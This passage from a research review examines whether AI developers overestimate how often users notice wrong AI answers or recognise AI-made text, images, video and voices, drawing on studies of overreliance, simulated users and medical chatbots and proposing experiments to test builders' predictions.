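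Asking builders to think about users can change whom they try to protect. *Farsight* (2024) studied people who were prototyping AI applications and repeatedly asked them to imagine possible harms. Some began with ways the AI could fail, such as a wrong summary, and others with high-stakes uses in medicine, finance or law. One participant reported focusing on "protecting the AI company" in the first exercise and thinking more about the people using the product by the third. A builder trying to protect the company isn't making a prediction about users, so the resulting design shouldn't be treated as evidence of one.

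These explanations lead to different expectations about what a team would say in private, and about what it would do if it learned the true figure:

| Explanation | Private estimate of how many users notice | Likely response to learning that few do |
|---|---|---|
| Curse of knowledge | Too high, especially for errors the builder knows about | Strengthen the warning or add a check |
| Third-person effect | Lower than the builder's estimate for themselves, but possibly still too high | Strengthen the design if the estimate was too high |
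| Commercial incentives | May be accurate | Keep the design if a stronger one would cost sales |
| Fear of liability | May be accurate | Keep a notice that protects the company |
| Responsibility left to users | May be accurate, or may not exist | Keep the design, because users should check |

Confidential estimates would be the best way to distinguish bias from incentives. Researchers could pay individual developers for accurate estimates and promise not to show the answers to their employers. If the estimates were still far too high, that would be evidence of bias. If they were accurate but the developers' teams had still shipped a faint footer, that would suggest incentives or a belief that users are responsible. Researchers could then give the teams the true figure and see whether they changed the design. A team might leave it unchanged because it had no budget, so it would help to offer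 some teams a stronger design that was already built.

### Replacing the guess

A team can avoid much of this uncertainty by measuring what its users notice. If it has nothing to test yet, it can at least ask how visible the product's errors are likely to be. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) offers seven grids for finding problems in an AI product before anyone builds it, based on 774 cases of AI use, including 261 cases of harm. Each grid has nine squares, and colours mark the riskier ones.

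One of the grids rates errors by how easy they are to detect and how much effort they take to deal with. A spelling mistake in a word processor is easy to detect, while a miscounted step on a fitness tracker is hard to detect. Ignoring an irrelevant film recommendation takes little effort, but correcting a fraud detection system may mean retraining the model. Drafting legal motions with ChatGPT falls in a high-risk region because invented citations are hard to spot, and a lawyer who verifies every citation and argument loses the time the tool was supposed to save.

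Who checks the output matters as much as the kind of error. Saxena and colleagues compare two uses of language models. The owner of the technology site Gizmodo used one to write and automatically publish entertainment articles, which were often full of factual errors. The language-learning company Duolingo used one to suggest lesson material to its teaching experts, who might keep the best three sentences out of ten. These experts expected bad suggestions and could quickly discard them. Duolingo's team could not have safely assumed that learners would spot the same mistakes, because learners don't yet know the language.

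The grid prompts a team to think about detection early, but the team still decides which square its product belongs in. An engineer who knows which citations are false could easily place the legal assistant too far towards "easy to detect". Saxena and colleagues recommend that people with technical, ethical and design expertise make the judgement together. This might help if some of them don't already know the errors, but not if the engineer explains them all first. The researchers demonstrated the grids on existing AI products but did not test whether teams using them estimate detection more accurately.

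Microsoft gives product teams more detailed questions in its overreliance framework, which Passi, Dhanorkar and colleagues (2025) also issued as a technical report, *Overreliance risk identification and mitigation framework*. It warns that rare mistakes may be harder to detect, and that the risk of overreliance is higher for users who know little about AI, lack expertise in the subject or are new to the task. People who build a product tend to know about AI and be familiar with the task, so their own experience of using it is an especially misleading guide to how these users will manage. The framework also suggests imagining a news headline about a company that lost millions by relying on faulty AI output. This could make a team take the consequences seriously, but it doesn't help them estimate how many users would have noticed the fault.

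Microsoft lists usability tests that measure how accurately people complete a task, but only as a way to assess countermeasures. Teams would do better to run these tests at the start as well, when they are judging how hard mistakes are to detect. Red teaming can't replace them, because a red teamer finding an error is weak evidence that someone trying to finish a report will notice it.

Such a test could follow *EduPanel* by planting known errors among correct answers and counting how often users object to each. The experts in that study caught 51% of the mistakes where the AI found something that wasn't there, but only 40% of those where it missed something that was. A team that tested only the first type would have overestimated how well its users notice omissions. The experts also revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 17% where it was right.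 Many disagreed with a mistake without changing anything, so a test should record what people do as well as what they object to.

Even a small test can correct a large overestimate. The invented team expected users to notice 60% of errors and would accept a footer only if they noticed more than half. If it showed 50 typical users one wrong answer each and 10 noticed, its estimate would be 20%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to rule out 60%, but not to compare two similar warnings. The team would have to repeat the test for each important type of error, and it shouldn't tell users beforehand that they are looking for mistakes.

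*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes exercises that organisations already using an AI system can run to find out whether their staff recognise mistakes in its advice. It also outlines an experiment to test whether one or two drills, each followed by feedback, would reduce overreliance, but warns that the result might not apply to other workplaces or other ways of correcting people. Drills at a customer's office could give a developer a recognition rate from people doing their usual work, which a laboratory test can't.

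### Simulated users

Many researchers and developers now use language models to simulate users, because testing with people is slow and expensive. But a model may have learned the correct answer in training, and so reject a wrong answer that an ordinary customer would accept. A team that relied on such a model could overestimate how well users spot errors, as it could if it tested an expert in place of a novice.

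Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested whether models rely on AI answers as often as people do. In the study they replicated, Rel-A.I., 50 people saw only the beginning of an AI agent's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to use the answer or look it up themselves. The 90 questions covered five subjects, from college mathematics to law. Wang and Hu gave the same questions to several language models, although they had to reconstruct which expression of certainty went with which question.

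The models' errors ran in different directions. These figures are averages over the five subjects, calculated from the published rates:

| Who decides | Relied on a confident answer | Relied on a moderately confident answer | Relied on an unsure answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 54% | 9% |
| Mistral Small | 43% | 33% | 11% |
| Qwen 72B | 35% | 22% | 0.3% |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 93% | 93% | 77% |

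A team that used Mistral Small would conclude that more than half of its users look things up when the assistant sounds certain, when only about 13% of people did. It would greatly overestimate its users' skepticism. A team that used Phi 3.5 mini would make the opposite mistake, and think that most users accept answers that the assistant itself presents as doubtful. (Wang and Hu tested Phi by collecting its decisions and the other two by measuring the probability of each choice, so the models are not strictly comparable with one another.)

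Mistral Small came closest to the human rates among the models tested in this second way, but was still off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Models might still be useful if they correctly predicted differences between subjects, such as people relying more on mathematics than on law. Mistral Small's error on these differences averaged 8.3 points. Wang and Hu calculated that assuming no difference between subjects would give a smaller error, 4.6 points, and that repeating the study with new people would give an error of about 3.5.

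The comparison rests on one study of 50 people, and the largest model had 72 billion parameters, so stronger models might do better. It also measures whether people decide to rely on an answer before seeing it, not whether they recognise a wrong one. Wang and Hu had no answer key, so they could not tell how far the models' choices reflected knowledge of the right answers. It is plausible but untested that simulated users are affected by something like the curse of knowledge.

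*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people who played customers in 165 airline and shop service tasks, all dealing with the same AI agent. It combined six measures, including how users reacted to errors, into a score out of 100 for similarity to people. The best simulator scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7 when compared with other people. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, a model's general ability didn't reliably predict how well it imitated users.

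The simulated customers were too cooperative. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, whereas people were more likely to push back. They also gave complete information early, which helped the agent succeed more often than it did with people. Simulators also rated the conversations too generously, with GPT-5.1 overestimating the agent's overall score by 18% of the rating scale. A team could conclude from these results that its product serves customers better than it does. It is less clear what the team would conclude about error recognition, because a simulator that changes course may have detected the mistake without objecting to it.

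Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar comparison on 18 shop service tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate with American users differed from its rate with simulated users by 15.1 percentage points on average. On one group of moderately difficult tasks, the agent succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users but only 39.0% with Americans. On the hardest tasks, it never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. Part of this last difference may be chance, because the researchers chose those tasks on the basis that all five simulated attempts had failed.

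Simulation also worked better for some people than for others. The average difference was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Developers who rely on simulated users could therefore misjudge some customers much more than others, and an overall average would hide this. Simulated users may still be useful for finding conversations that break down, but teams need to ask real people to learn how many notice a wrong answer.

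### The missing experiment

A direct test would apply the picture-change experiment's method to real AI products and the people who build them. Researchers could collect 40 answers from an assistant, half of them wrong, and recruit engineers, designers and product managers who work on similar products. Each builder would predict the percentage of users who would object to each answer. These percentages would be predicted hit rates for the wrong answers and predicted false alarm rates for the correct ones.

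The researchers would randomly vary what they tell builders about each answer. For some answers, builders would receive no information. For others, they would learn only what kinds of mistake the assistant makes, such as inventing citations, which is closer to what a team knows when it designs a footer. For the rest, they would learn whether the answer was right and, if not, exactly what was wrong. Each answer would appear in all three conditions for different builders, so a difference in predictions could not come from some errors being easier to spot. The researchers would also have to ask whether builders had found an error unaided, because in the picture experiment the students who did so made the highest predictions.

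Real users of the product would then see the same answers while doing an ordinary task. The researchers would record whether users suspected each answer, checked it and acted on it, and compare the results with the predictions. Paying builders for accurate predictions and promising them confidentiality would give them less reason to defend their company. If 100 builders judged an answer under the same condition and their predictions had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the average prediction would have a margin of error of about 5 points. With 400 users per answer, a hit rate of 20% would have a margin of about 4 points. Splitting the builders among three conditions would widen their margin to about 8 points for a single answer, but averaging over 20 wrong answers would narrow it again.

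Suppose users notice 20% of the errors. If builders predict 28% without information and 55% when they know the exact mistake, knowing the mistake added 27 points, and the curse of knowledge explains most of the gap. If they predict 55% in both cases, they are too optimistic for some other reason. If they predict about 20% in both cases, they do not overestimate their users, and weak warnings need another explanation. People outside the industry should make the same predictions with the same information. If they also predict 55% when they know the exact mistake, that would suggest that builders have an ordinary human bias rather than one specific to building AI.

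Builders should also estimate how many of the errors they would have caught themselves, and judge some answers before learning anything about them. This would show whether they rate users' ability below their own, as the third-person effect implies, and whether they also overestimate their own. Researchers could run the same experiment on source recognition, using voice clips or images and telling builders which ones came from AI.

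## Experiments on telling AI-made content from human work

Researchers have measured how well people tell AI-made content from human work far more often than they have asked developers to predict it. In most experiments, people look at or listen to a mix of AI-made and human-made items and say which are which. Guessing is usually right half the time, and many results are not much better. But accuracy varies widely with the medium, the generator and the person judging, so a developer who knows of only one result could easily overestimate or underestimate how well users do.

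### Thirty recent studies

Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026. They gave 34 estimates of accuracy, because four of the studies had results for more than one setting. In 17 studies, the researchers reported that they could not be confident that people did better than chance. Ramos also calculated a 95% confidence interval for each estimate and counted how many lay entirely above 50%:

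| Medium | Estimates | Reliably above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 3 | 3 |
| Images | 7 | 3 |
| Text | 24 | 2 |

The count for text is low partly because many of the studies were small. Ramos based each interval on the number of raters, regardless of how many items each rater judged. With this method, a study with 60% accuracy needs about 97 raters for its interval to exclude 50%. Only five of the 21 text studies had that many, and seven had fewer than ten. In one study, two people who assess applications to a physical therapy course recognised AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. Ramos's method can't count this as better than chance, because even a perfect score from two raters gives an interval of 34% to 100%.

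A wide interval is reasonable here, since two raters tell us little about raters in general. But it means many of the text studies could not have detected a modest skill. The five larger text studies are better evidence, and they mostly support Ramos's conclusion that people do not reliably beat chance. In one of them, 151 consumers judging restaurant reviews were right 53.2% of the time. People clearly did better only in a Hungarian study of narrative texts, where 576 readers identified the author correctly in 66% of cases.

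Ramos did not combine the results into one average because the studies differed too much, covering material from poems to radiology reports. The review draws on only one database, Scopus, and includes no studies of video. Ramos screened the 22,541 search results in order of relevance and stopped after 1,200, because the last 100 contained nothing suitable.

People can do reliably better than chance and still make many mistakes. One of the three voice studies, by Barrington and colleagues, tested 294 listeners on cloned voices. According to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), the listeners were right about 60% of the time when asked whether a voice was AI-generated, and they judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. Barrington and colleagues concluded that people are poorly equipped to identify cloned voices, although their result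 counts as a success in the table above.

### Images

Ramos groups the results by medium, but recognition can depend more on which model made the content. In one of the image studies, Högemann and colleagues found that 104 adults recognised 63.7% of AI images overall, but only 29% of those made by FLUX.1-dev.

Results also depend on how researchers choose the images. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) tested 165 people on pictures of men and women from Midjourney v7, and they were right 54% of the time. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic pictures, reasoning that people who post AI images online do the same. Accuracy on individual pictures ranged from 26% to 87%, so a team that tried only a few could greatly overestimate or underestimate how well people recognise AI images.

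People did much better in Kim and Kim's *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026). The 1,664 participants judged portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 alongside real photographs, and were right 85.2% of the time. A follow-up by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, suggests this may be because the task was unusually narrow and clean. Every item was a single face, the AI portraits were recreations of real photographs in the same collection, and participants first got feedback on four practice portraits. People may also be learning to spot AI images as they see more of them, but this could not be tested with the data.

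Accuracy in that experiment fell from about 88% among people in their twenties to about 66% among people in their sixties. A young design team that judged customers by its own results could therefore overestimate older customers' accuracy by more than 20 points. Using an AI model to simulate customers would make the overestimate larger. Kim and colleagues gave the same portraits to 19 models, and the best, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 92.8%, about 27 points above people in their sixties.

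### Video and voices

In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 people 18 real video clips and 18 AI-generated ones. Participants recognised as AI-generated only 43% of the clips that Google's Veo 3 had made from a written description. They recognised 49% of the clips in which Wan VACE had extended real footage beyond its original frame, and 79% of those in which LTX Video had animated a still image. There were only six clips of each kind, so a few unusually convincing ones could have changed these figures considerably.

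Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, tested whether 973 American adults could tell AI-generated clips of everyday scenes, such as people cooking, from real ones. The AI clips came from Veo 3, Midjourney and OpenAI's Sora 2. Participants correctly identified 61.5% of the AI clips and 63.5% of the real ones. Both studies removed the sound, although sound could have given some clips away or made them more convincing.

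In an online game reported in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), 1,768 people judged real recordings and fakes from 138 speech systems. Players recognised 71.2% of the fakes but wrongly called 35.9% of the real recordings fake. They recognised about 75% of the fakes from one older type of system but only 61.3% of those from commercial services such as ElevenLabs. A company that relied on the 71.2% average would therefore overestimate by about 10 percentage points how often its customers recognise a synthetic voice bought from one of these services.

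The image and video generators in all these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Output from newer ones may be harder to recognise, although people have also had more time to get used to AI content.

### People who use AI to write

The largest difference in how well people recognise AI-made content comes from an experiment on text by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They hired nine freelancers to judge the same 60 non-fiction articles, half from American publications and half written by GPT-4o. Each AI article had the same title and subtitle as one of the human articles, so the freelancers couldn't tell them apart by topic. Five of the freelancers often used language models for writing and editing. The other four used them only for other tasks, or not at all.

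The four non-experts had an average hit rate of 56.7% and a false alarm rate of about 52%, so they called AI articles AI hardly more often than human ones. The five frequent users averaged 92.7% and about 4%, without any training or feedback. (The paper's table and text differ slightly on the false alarm rates, giving 51.7% and 52.5% for the non-experts, and 4.0% and 3.3% for the frequent users. The frequent users' individual scores average 3.3%.)

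The frequent users then judged four more sets of 60 articles. The researchers had paraphrased some of these articles and told the model to make others sound more human. The majority vote of the five users was wrong on only one of the 300 articles. They often looked for words that language models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", or for formulaic structures, such as a vaguely optimistic conclusion. The non-experts tended to treat any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. They also took correct grammar as a sign of a human author, although the human writers made more grammatical errors.

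Many AI builders probably recognise AI-generated articles as well as frequent users do. A builder who assumed that other users had the same skill would expect them to recognise 93% of AI articles, but they recognise only 57%. They also mistake about half of the human articles for AI-generated ones, which the builder would not expect.

Other developers may be closer to the non-experts, especially engineers who use AI for code and seldom read its prose. Their experience would also be a poor guide, because the non-experts didn't know how badly they were doing. The non-experts rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average, close to the frequent users' 4.39.

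Russell and colleagues' group had only five people. One had scored almost perfectly in a first trial, so the researchers looked for four more with a similar background. All four also did well, which suggests that the background matters, but larger studies have found weaker effects of experience. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues tested 255 Czech speakers and found that those who used AI more often were no better at recognising text from GPT-4o. The researchers asked how often people used AI, but not whether they used it to write, and the texts were only about 100 words long. Among Müller and Choong's listeners, people who rated themselves experts in information technology scored only about 4 points higher than everyone else.

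It is also unclear whether the frequent users' skill would hold for newer models. The most advanced model in the experiment was o1-pro, which OpenAI released while the research was under way. Four of the five frequent users recognised at least 90% of its articles, but the fifth recognised only 16.7%, and none of those written to sound more human. This person relied too heavily on informality as a sign of a human author. The group's majority vote still caught nearly all of the o1-pro articles. Some online communities also judge content together, but a user reading alone has no one else to correct a mistake.

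No one appears to have published a test of similar readers on the language models of 2026. Those models' writing probably still contains signs for such readers to find. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 could tell whether a person or an AI had written a text's prose 94% of the time. But a model may well use patterns that people can't see, so we can't infer from this result how well human readers would do.

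### When most content is human

About half the items in these experiments usually come from AI. If AI items are rarer in a product, most of the items that people suspect may be human work. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 articles on a website come from AI. At the rates in Russell and colleagues' experiment, a non-expert would flag about 57 of them as AI, but also about 468 of the 900 human articles. About 11% of the flagged articles would be from AI, compared with 10% if the reader had picked articles at random. A frequent user of AI would flag about 93 AI articles and 36 human ones, so about 72% of the flags would be right.

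The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (b × h) ÷ (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of items that come from AI, h is the hit rate and f is the false alarm rate. Applying it to the other experiments, again with 10% of items from AI, gives:

| Experiment | Material | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, non-experts | GPT-4o articles | 57% | 52% | 11% |
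| *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, frequent users | GPT-4o articles | 93% | 4% | 72% |
| Pavão | Midjourney v7 images | 52% | 44% | 12% |
| Kim and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 portraits | 85% | 14% | 40% |
| Xue and colleagues | Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney video | 62% | 37% | 16% |
| Müller and Choong | 138 speech systems | 71% | 36% | 18% |

Even the people who did so well on portraits would be wrong about most of the pictures they flagged. If only 1% of articles came from AI, about four in five of the frequent users' flags would also be wrong. In either case, a team that let users report suspected AI content would spend most of its time reviewing human work.

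The calculation assumes that people behave the same way whatever the share of AI items. But they would probably flag fewer items as AI-made if they thought AI content was rare, which would lower both their hit rate and their false alarm rate.

### When nobody mentions AI

Participants in these experiments know that some items come from AI because the researchers ask them to identify which, whereas users of a product often have no reason to ask whether something is AI-made. Ramos describes a small experiment by Kober and colleagues in which 21 women held text conversations with an AI and with a human experimenter. Participants who knew beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot identified their partner correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't know.

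A difference of 33 points is large, but with so few participants its true size is very uncertain. It may also be specific to conversation, since someone reading a review can't test a suspicion by asking a trick question. Even the 52% comes from people who eventually had to say what they thought their partner was, so it doesn't show how many would have wondered whether it was a chatbot without being asked.

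Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, studied whether it occurs to people that a message might involve AI. They asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email and to give their impression of the sender. One group read that the sender had written the email alone, and a second read that AI had written it. A third read that the sender might or might not have used AI, and a fourth saw no mention of AI.

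Participants thought much worse of senders who they knew had used AI. If the fourth group had considered that possibility, their impressions should therefore have fallen somewhere between those of the two groups who knew. Zhu and Molnar express this as a weighted average:

impression when unsure = p × (impression if AI wrote it) + (1 − p) × (impression if a person wrote it)

where p is how likely the reader thinks it is that AI wrote the message. Suppose that, on a seven-point scale, readers give 6 to a sender who wrote the email and 4 to one who used AI. A reader who thinks both equally likely should give 5.

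Participants who saw no mention of AI formed almost the same impressions as those who knew that a person had written the email. The first group responded as if p were close to zero, even though 46% of all participants had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. Participants who read that the sender might have used AI also formed overly positive impressions. The experiment measured impressions of imaginary senders, so some people may have suspected AI without letting it affect their answer. This is less likely because those who knew about the AI clearly held it against the sender.

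If a team plays its synthetic voice to test users and asks whether it is AI, they may therefore recognise it much more often than people using the product will. The team could instead let people use the product normally and ask them afterwards who or what they had been dealing with. Developers can't easily imagine using the product without knowing that AI is involved, because they always know.

### What suspicion changes

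Loth and colleagues found that people who knew more about fake news were somewhat more inclined to think a news item came from a machine, but were hardly any more accurate. When people become more suspicious without getting better at telling the two apart, they correctly identify more AI-made items but also mistake more human work for AI.

Müller and Choong compared their results with those of a similar game from 2021, in which 472 people judged 13 speech systems. Listeners called 35.9% of real recordings fake, up from 27.3%, but recognised about the same share of fakes as before (71.2%, compared with 72.9%). Müller and Choong conclude that people have come to distrust real speech, rather than become worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech.

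If distrust were the only change, however, listeners should also have caught more fakes. Psychologists separate skill from suspicion with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. People who can't distinguish AI from human items have a d′ of 0, however suspicious they are. The overall rates give a d′ of about 1.2 for 2021 and 0.9 for 2026. Listeners therefore seem to have become somewhat worse at telling fake speech from real, as well as more suspicious, presumably because the fakes have improved. Some of the real recordings in the newer game came from collections published after 2021 and may also have been harder to judge.

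Taking more time may help more than being suspicious. Loth and colleagues' participants judged a news item's origin correctly 47.8% of the time when they took 34 seconds or less, and 56.4% of the time when they took longer. Pavão also found that slower judgements of images were more accurate. These comparisons don't prove that slowing people down would improve their judgement, because people who took longer may already have been more careful or more able. But most people scrolling through a feed spend much less than 34 seconds on an item.

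Loth and colleagues' participants were also better at recognising AI-written news when it was false, identifying 58.6% of the false items as machine-written but only 44.6% of the true ones. People may have little reason to wonder where AI text came from if it contains no obvious mistakes.

### Confidence and feedback

On average, people can be quite good at predicting their own scores. Xue and colleagues asked participants beforehand how many of the 18 video clips they would judge correctly. They expected to get 61.9% right and got 62.5%. But the least accurate quarter expected 59% and got 45%, while the most accurate quarter expected 64% and got 82%. Some of this pattern is due to luck, because with only 18 clips the lowest scorers will include people who happened to guess badly. Still, people who did poorly seem to have had little idea that they would.

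Participants also overestimated how they ranked against other people, by 12.8 percentile points on average. Those who used AI more frequently judged the clips more accurately but also overestimated themselves more, so AI developers may misjudge their own ability to recognise AI-made content too.

In Milička and colleagues' experiment, each participant saw 17 pairs of texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and had to identify which was which. Participants who got no feedback were least accurate on the pairs they were most confident about, getting fewer than half of them right. Many assumed that the human text would be easier to read, but participants found the AI text easier to read in about 70% of the pairs, so this assumption led them to the wrong answer.

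Feedback largely corrected the problem. Participants who saw the correct answer after each pair were right 65.1% of the time overall, compared with 55.5% for those who didn't, and they improved as the experiment went on. The researchers didn't tell them what to look for. Participants apparently gave up wrong ideas about AI writing once they saw those ideas fail repeatedly.

Examples can also help. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) reports that seeing a few labelled images raised people's recognition of AI images from 42% to 56%. Their accuracy on real images also rose, from 78% to 82%, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. In Müller and Choong's game, which gave feedback after every recording, accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among people who had played more than 15, and it stopped improving after about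 20. Weaker players may have given up sooner, which would exaggerate the effect of practice.

Users rarely get such feedback outside an experiment. Someone who mistakes a synthetic voice for a real one usually never finds out, and so has no reason to doubt their ability. They could learn of the mistake from a label, but only if the content has one. Builders get feedback constantly, because they know which outputs came from their model. They have in effect had months of the training that helped Milička and colleagues' participants, and may not realise that their users have had none.

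### Forgetting which ideas came from AI

People can fail to recognise AI content even when they asked for it themselves. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026), 184 people gathered short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the oceans, then wrote a sentence about each. They thought of half the ideas themselves and took the other half from a chatbot. They also wrote half the sentences alone and half with the chatbot. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and had to say where each idea and sentence had come from.

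Their memory for the source of an idea depended on who had done which part of the work. These are the estimated chances of a correct answer:

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% |

When participants had written a sentence about the chatbot's idea, they usually remembered the idea as their own. Putting it into their own words may have made it feel like their own work. The effect could differ in everyday use, because participants had to paste in the chatbot's ideas and could change them only by deleting words. People who rework an idea more freely might find its source even harder to remember.

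Participants also overestimated how well they had remembered, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. This is a problem for products and publishers that rely on people to declare their AI use after finishing, since even honest people will leave some of it out. Zindulka and colleagues point to HaLLMark, a writing tool that stores prompts and the AI's contributions as the writer works, so the writer can look them up later.

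## Experiments on whether users notice wrong answers

People who know that an answer came from AI still have to work out whether it is right. Researchers test how well people do this by giving them a chatbot or search engine that answers some questions wrongly, often half of them, and recording whether they accept the answers. People often accept most of the wrong ones. The experiments also show that anything that makes users doubt wrong answers can make them doubt right ones too.

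### Where an error can get through

Blanchard and colleagues separate three steps, skepticism, verification and reliance, and a user can fail to catch a wrong answer at any of them. At the first step, the user may not suspect that anything is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong 13 times, and in nine of those cases people submitted it as their own. Their average confidence in those nine answers was 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than when they agreed with a right answer (5.97).

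People may also have doubts and not act on them. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which Liu and colleagues inserted plausible false information into a language model's replies to 77 people. Those who relied on the model most tended to accept the false information even after hesitating over it. Checking sources doesn't always prevent errors either. Participants in the think-aloud study checked sources in 30 tasks but still gave ChatGPT's wrong answer in four of them.

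At the last step, someone who has found a problem may use the answer anyway, perhaps because a deadline is close. Others reject an answer without finding anything wrong with it.

Users may suspect an answer because something in it looks odd, such as an implausible number, or because they know that AI often gets that kind of content wrong, as with legal citations. Most experiments have tested the first kind of suspicion. None of the experiments in the review compared content that AI often gets wrong with content it gets wrong less often, so they can't show whether people are more careful with the error-prone kind.

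Of the 18 studies Blanchard and colleagues list, all examined reliance, six also examined verification, two examined skepticism, and none covered all three. A developer may therefore learn, for example, that users accepted 80% of wrong answers without learning why. The reason matters because users who had doubts but did nothing need an easier way to check, while those who never had a doubt need a reason to be suspicious.

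### Medical advice from a chatbot

A model can do very well on its own and still be of little help to its users. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five responses, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or to join a control group, which could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used internet search or their own knowledge.

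The models did far better alone than with users:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | User named one in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

The control group was significantly better at naming conditions than the people with a chatbot, with 1.76 times the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing). If a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group would. The models alone chose the right response 56.3% of the time on average. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

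Some of the loss happened before users had any error to notice. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later.

Users then had to choose among the chatbot's suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users did little better than picking from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

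In an extreme case, two people sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room. The second person could not have known that almost the same message had produced the opposite answer.

A model's test score doesn't predict results like these because a test leaves out most of what users have to do. An exam question gives the model the relevant facts, and only the model's answer is scored. A worried user has to work out which facts matter, describe them, and pick the right suggestion from the reply. Bean and colleagues compared their participants' results with the models' scores on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions and found little relationship. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while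 its users scored below 20%. Simulated patients were also a poor substitute for human users, as simulated customers were in the studies described earlier.

A developer who relied on the 95% score would therefore greatly overestimate what users get from the product. But the users' score of under 34.5% doesn't measure how well they recognise errors, because many of them never received a relevant suggestion to accept or reject.

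### Why wrong answers look right

A chatbot's wrong answers can be just as fluent, confident and coherent as its right ones. People who know the subject can check an answer against their knowledge, but others have little except its style to judge it by. Blanchard and colleagues also cite a finding by Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) that people who know less about AI are more open to using it, because they are more likely to see it as magical. The users least able to spot an error may therefore be the least inclined to look for one, though the research did not test whether they rely more on wrong answers.

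Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in a language model's answers with the probability the model assigned to those answers, which users normally don't see. The researchers showed people each question with the model's explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be right. In total, 301 people judged answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o.

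The researchers measured two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between how well people's confidence and the model's confidence match the model's actual accuracy. People who read the models' normal explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and the model can separate right answers from wrong ones. The model did better on both measures, so it has information that would help users spot errors, but its ordinary explanations don't convey it. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

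These results come from unusually difficult questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right. People would probably overestimate a chatbot's accuracy by less if it were right more often.

### With web search one click away

People search much less once they have an AI answer, so they may catch fewer errors by looking answers up than a developer might expect. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people medical questions and let them use any source they liked. People without AI answers reported searching the internet for about 93% of the questions, compared with 19% for those who saw answers from an AI search engine.

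That experiment used answers from 2023, but a later one with a stronger model also found that people kept relying on AI even when they could easily check its answers. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. Three of the answers were wrong. A button on the page opened a Google search, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

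Eighty-two people visited non-AI websites on all six questions, and 63 never did. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked. Checking seems to have been mostly habit, and people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to do it. Only 1% of visits to non-AI websites were to links the chatbot gave.

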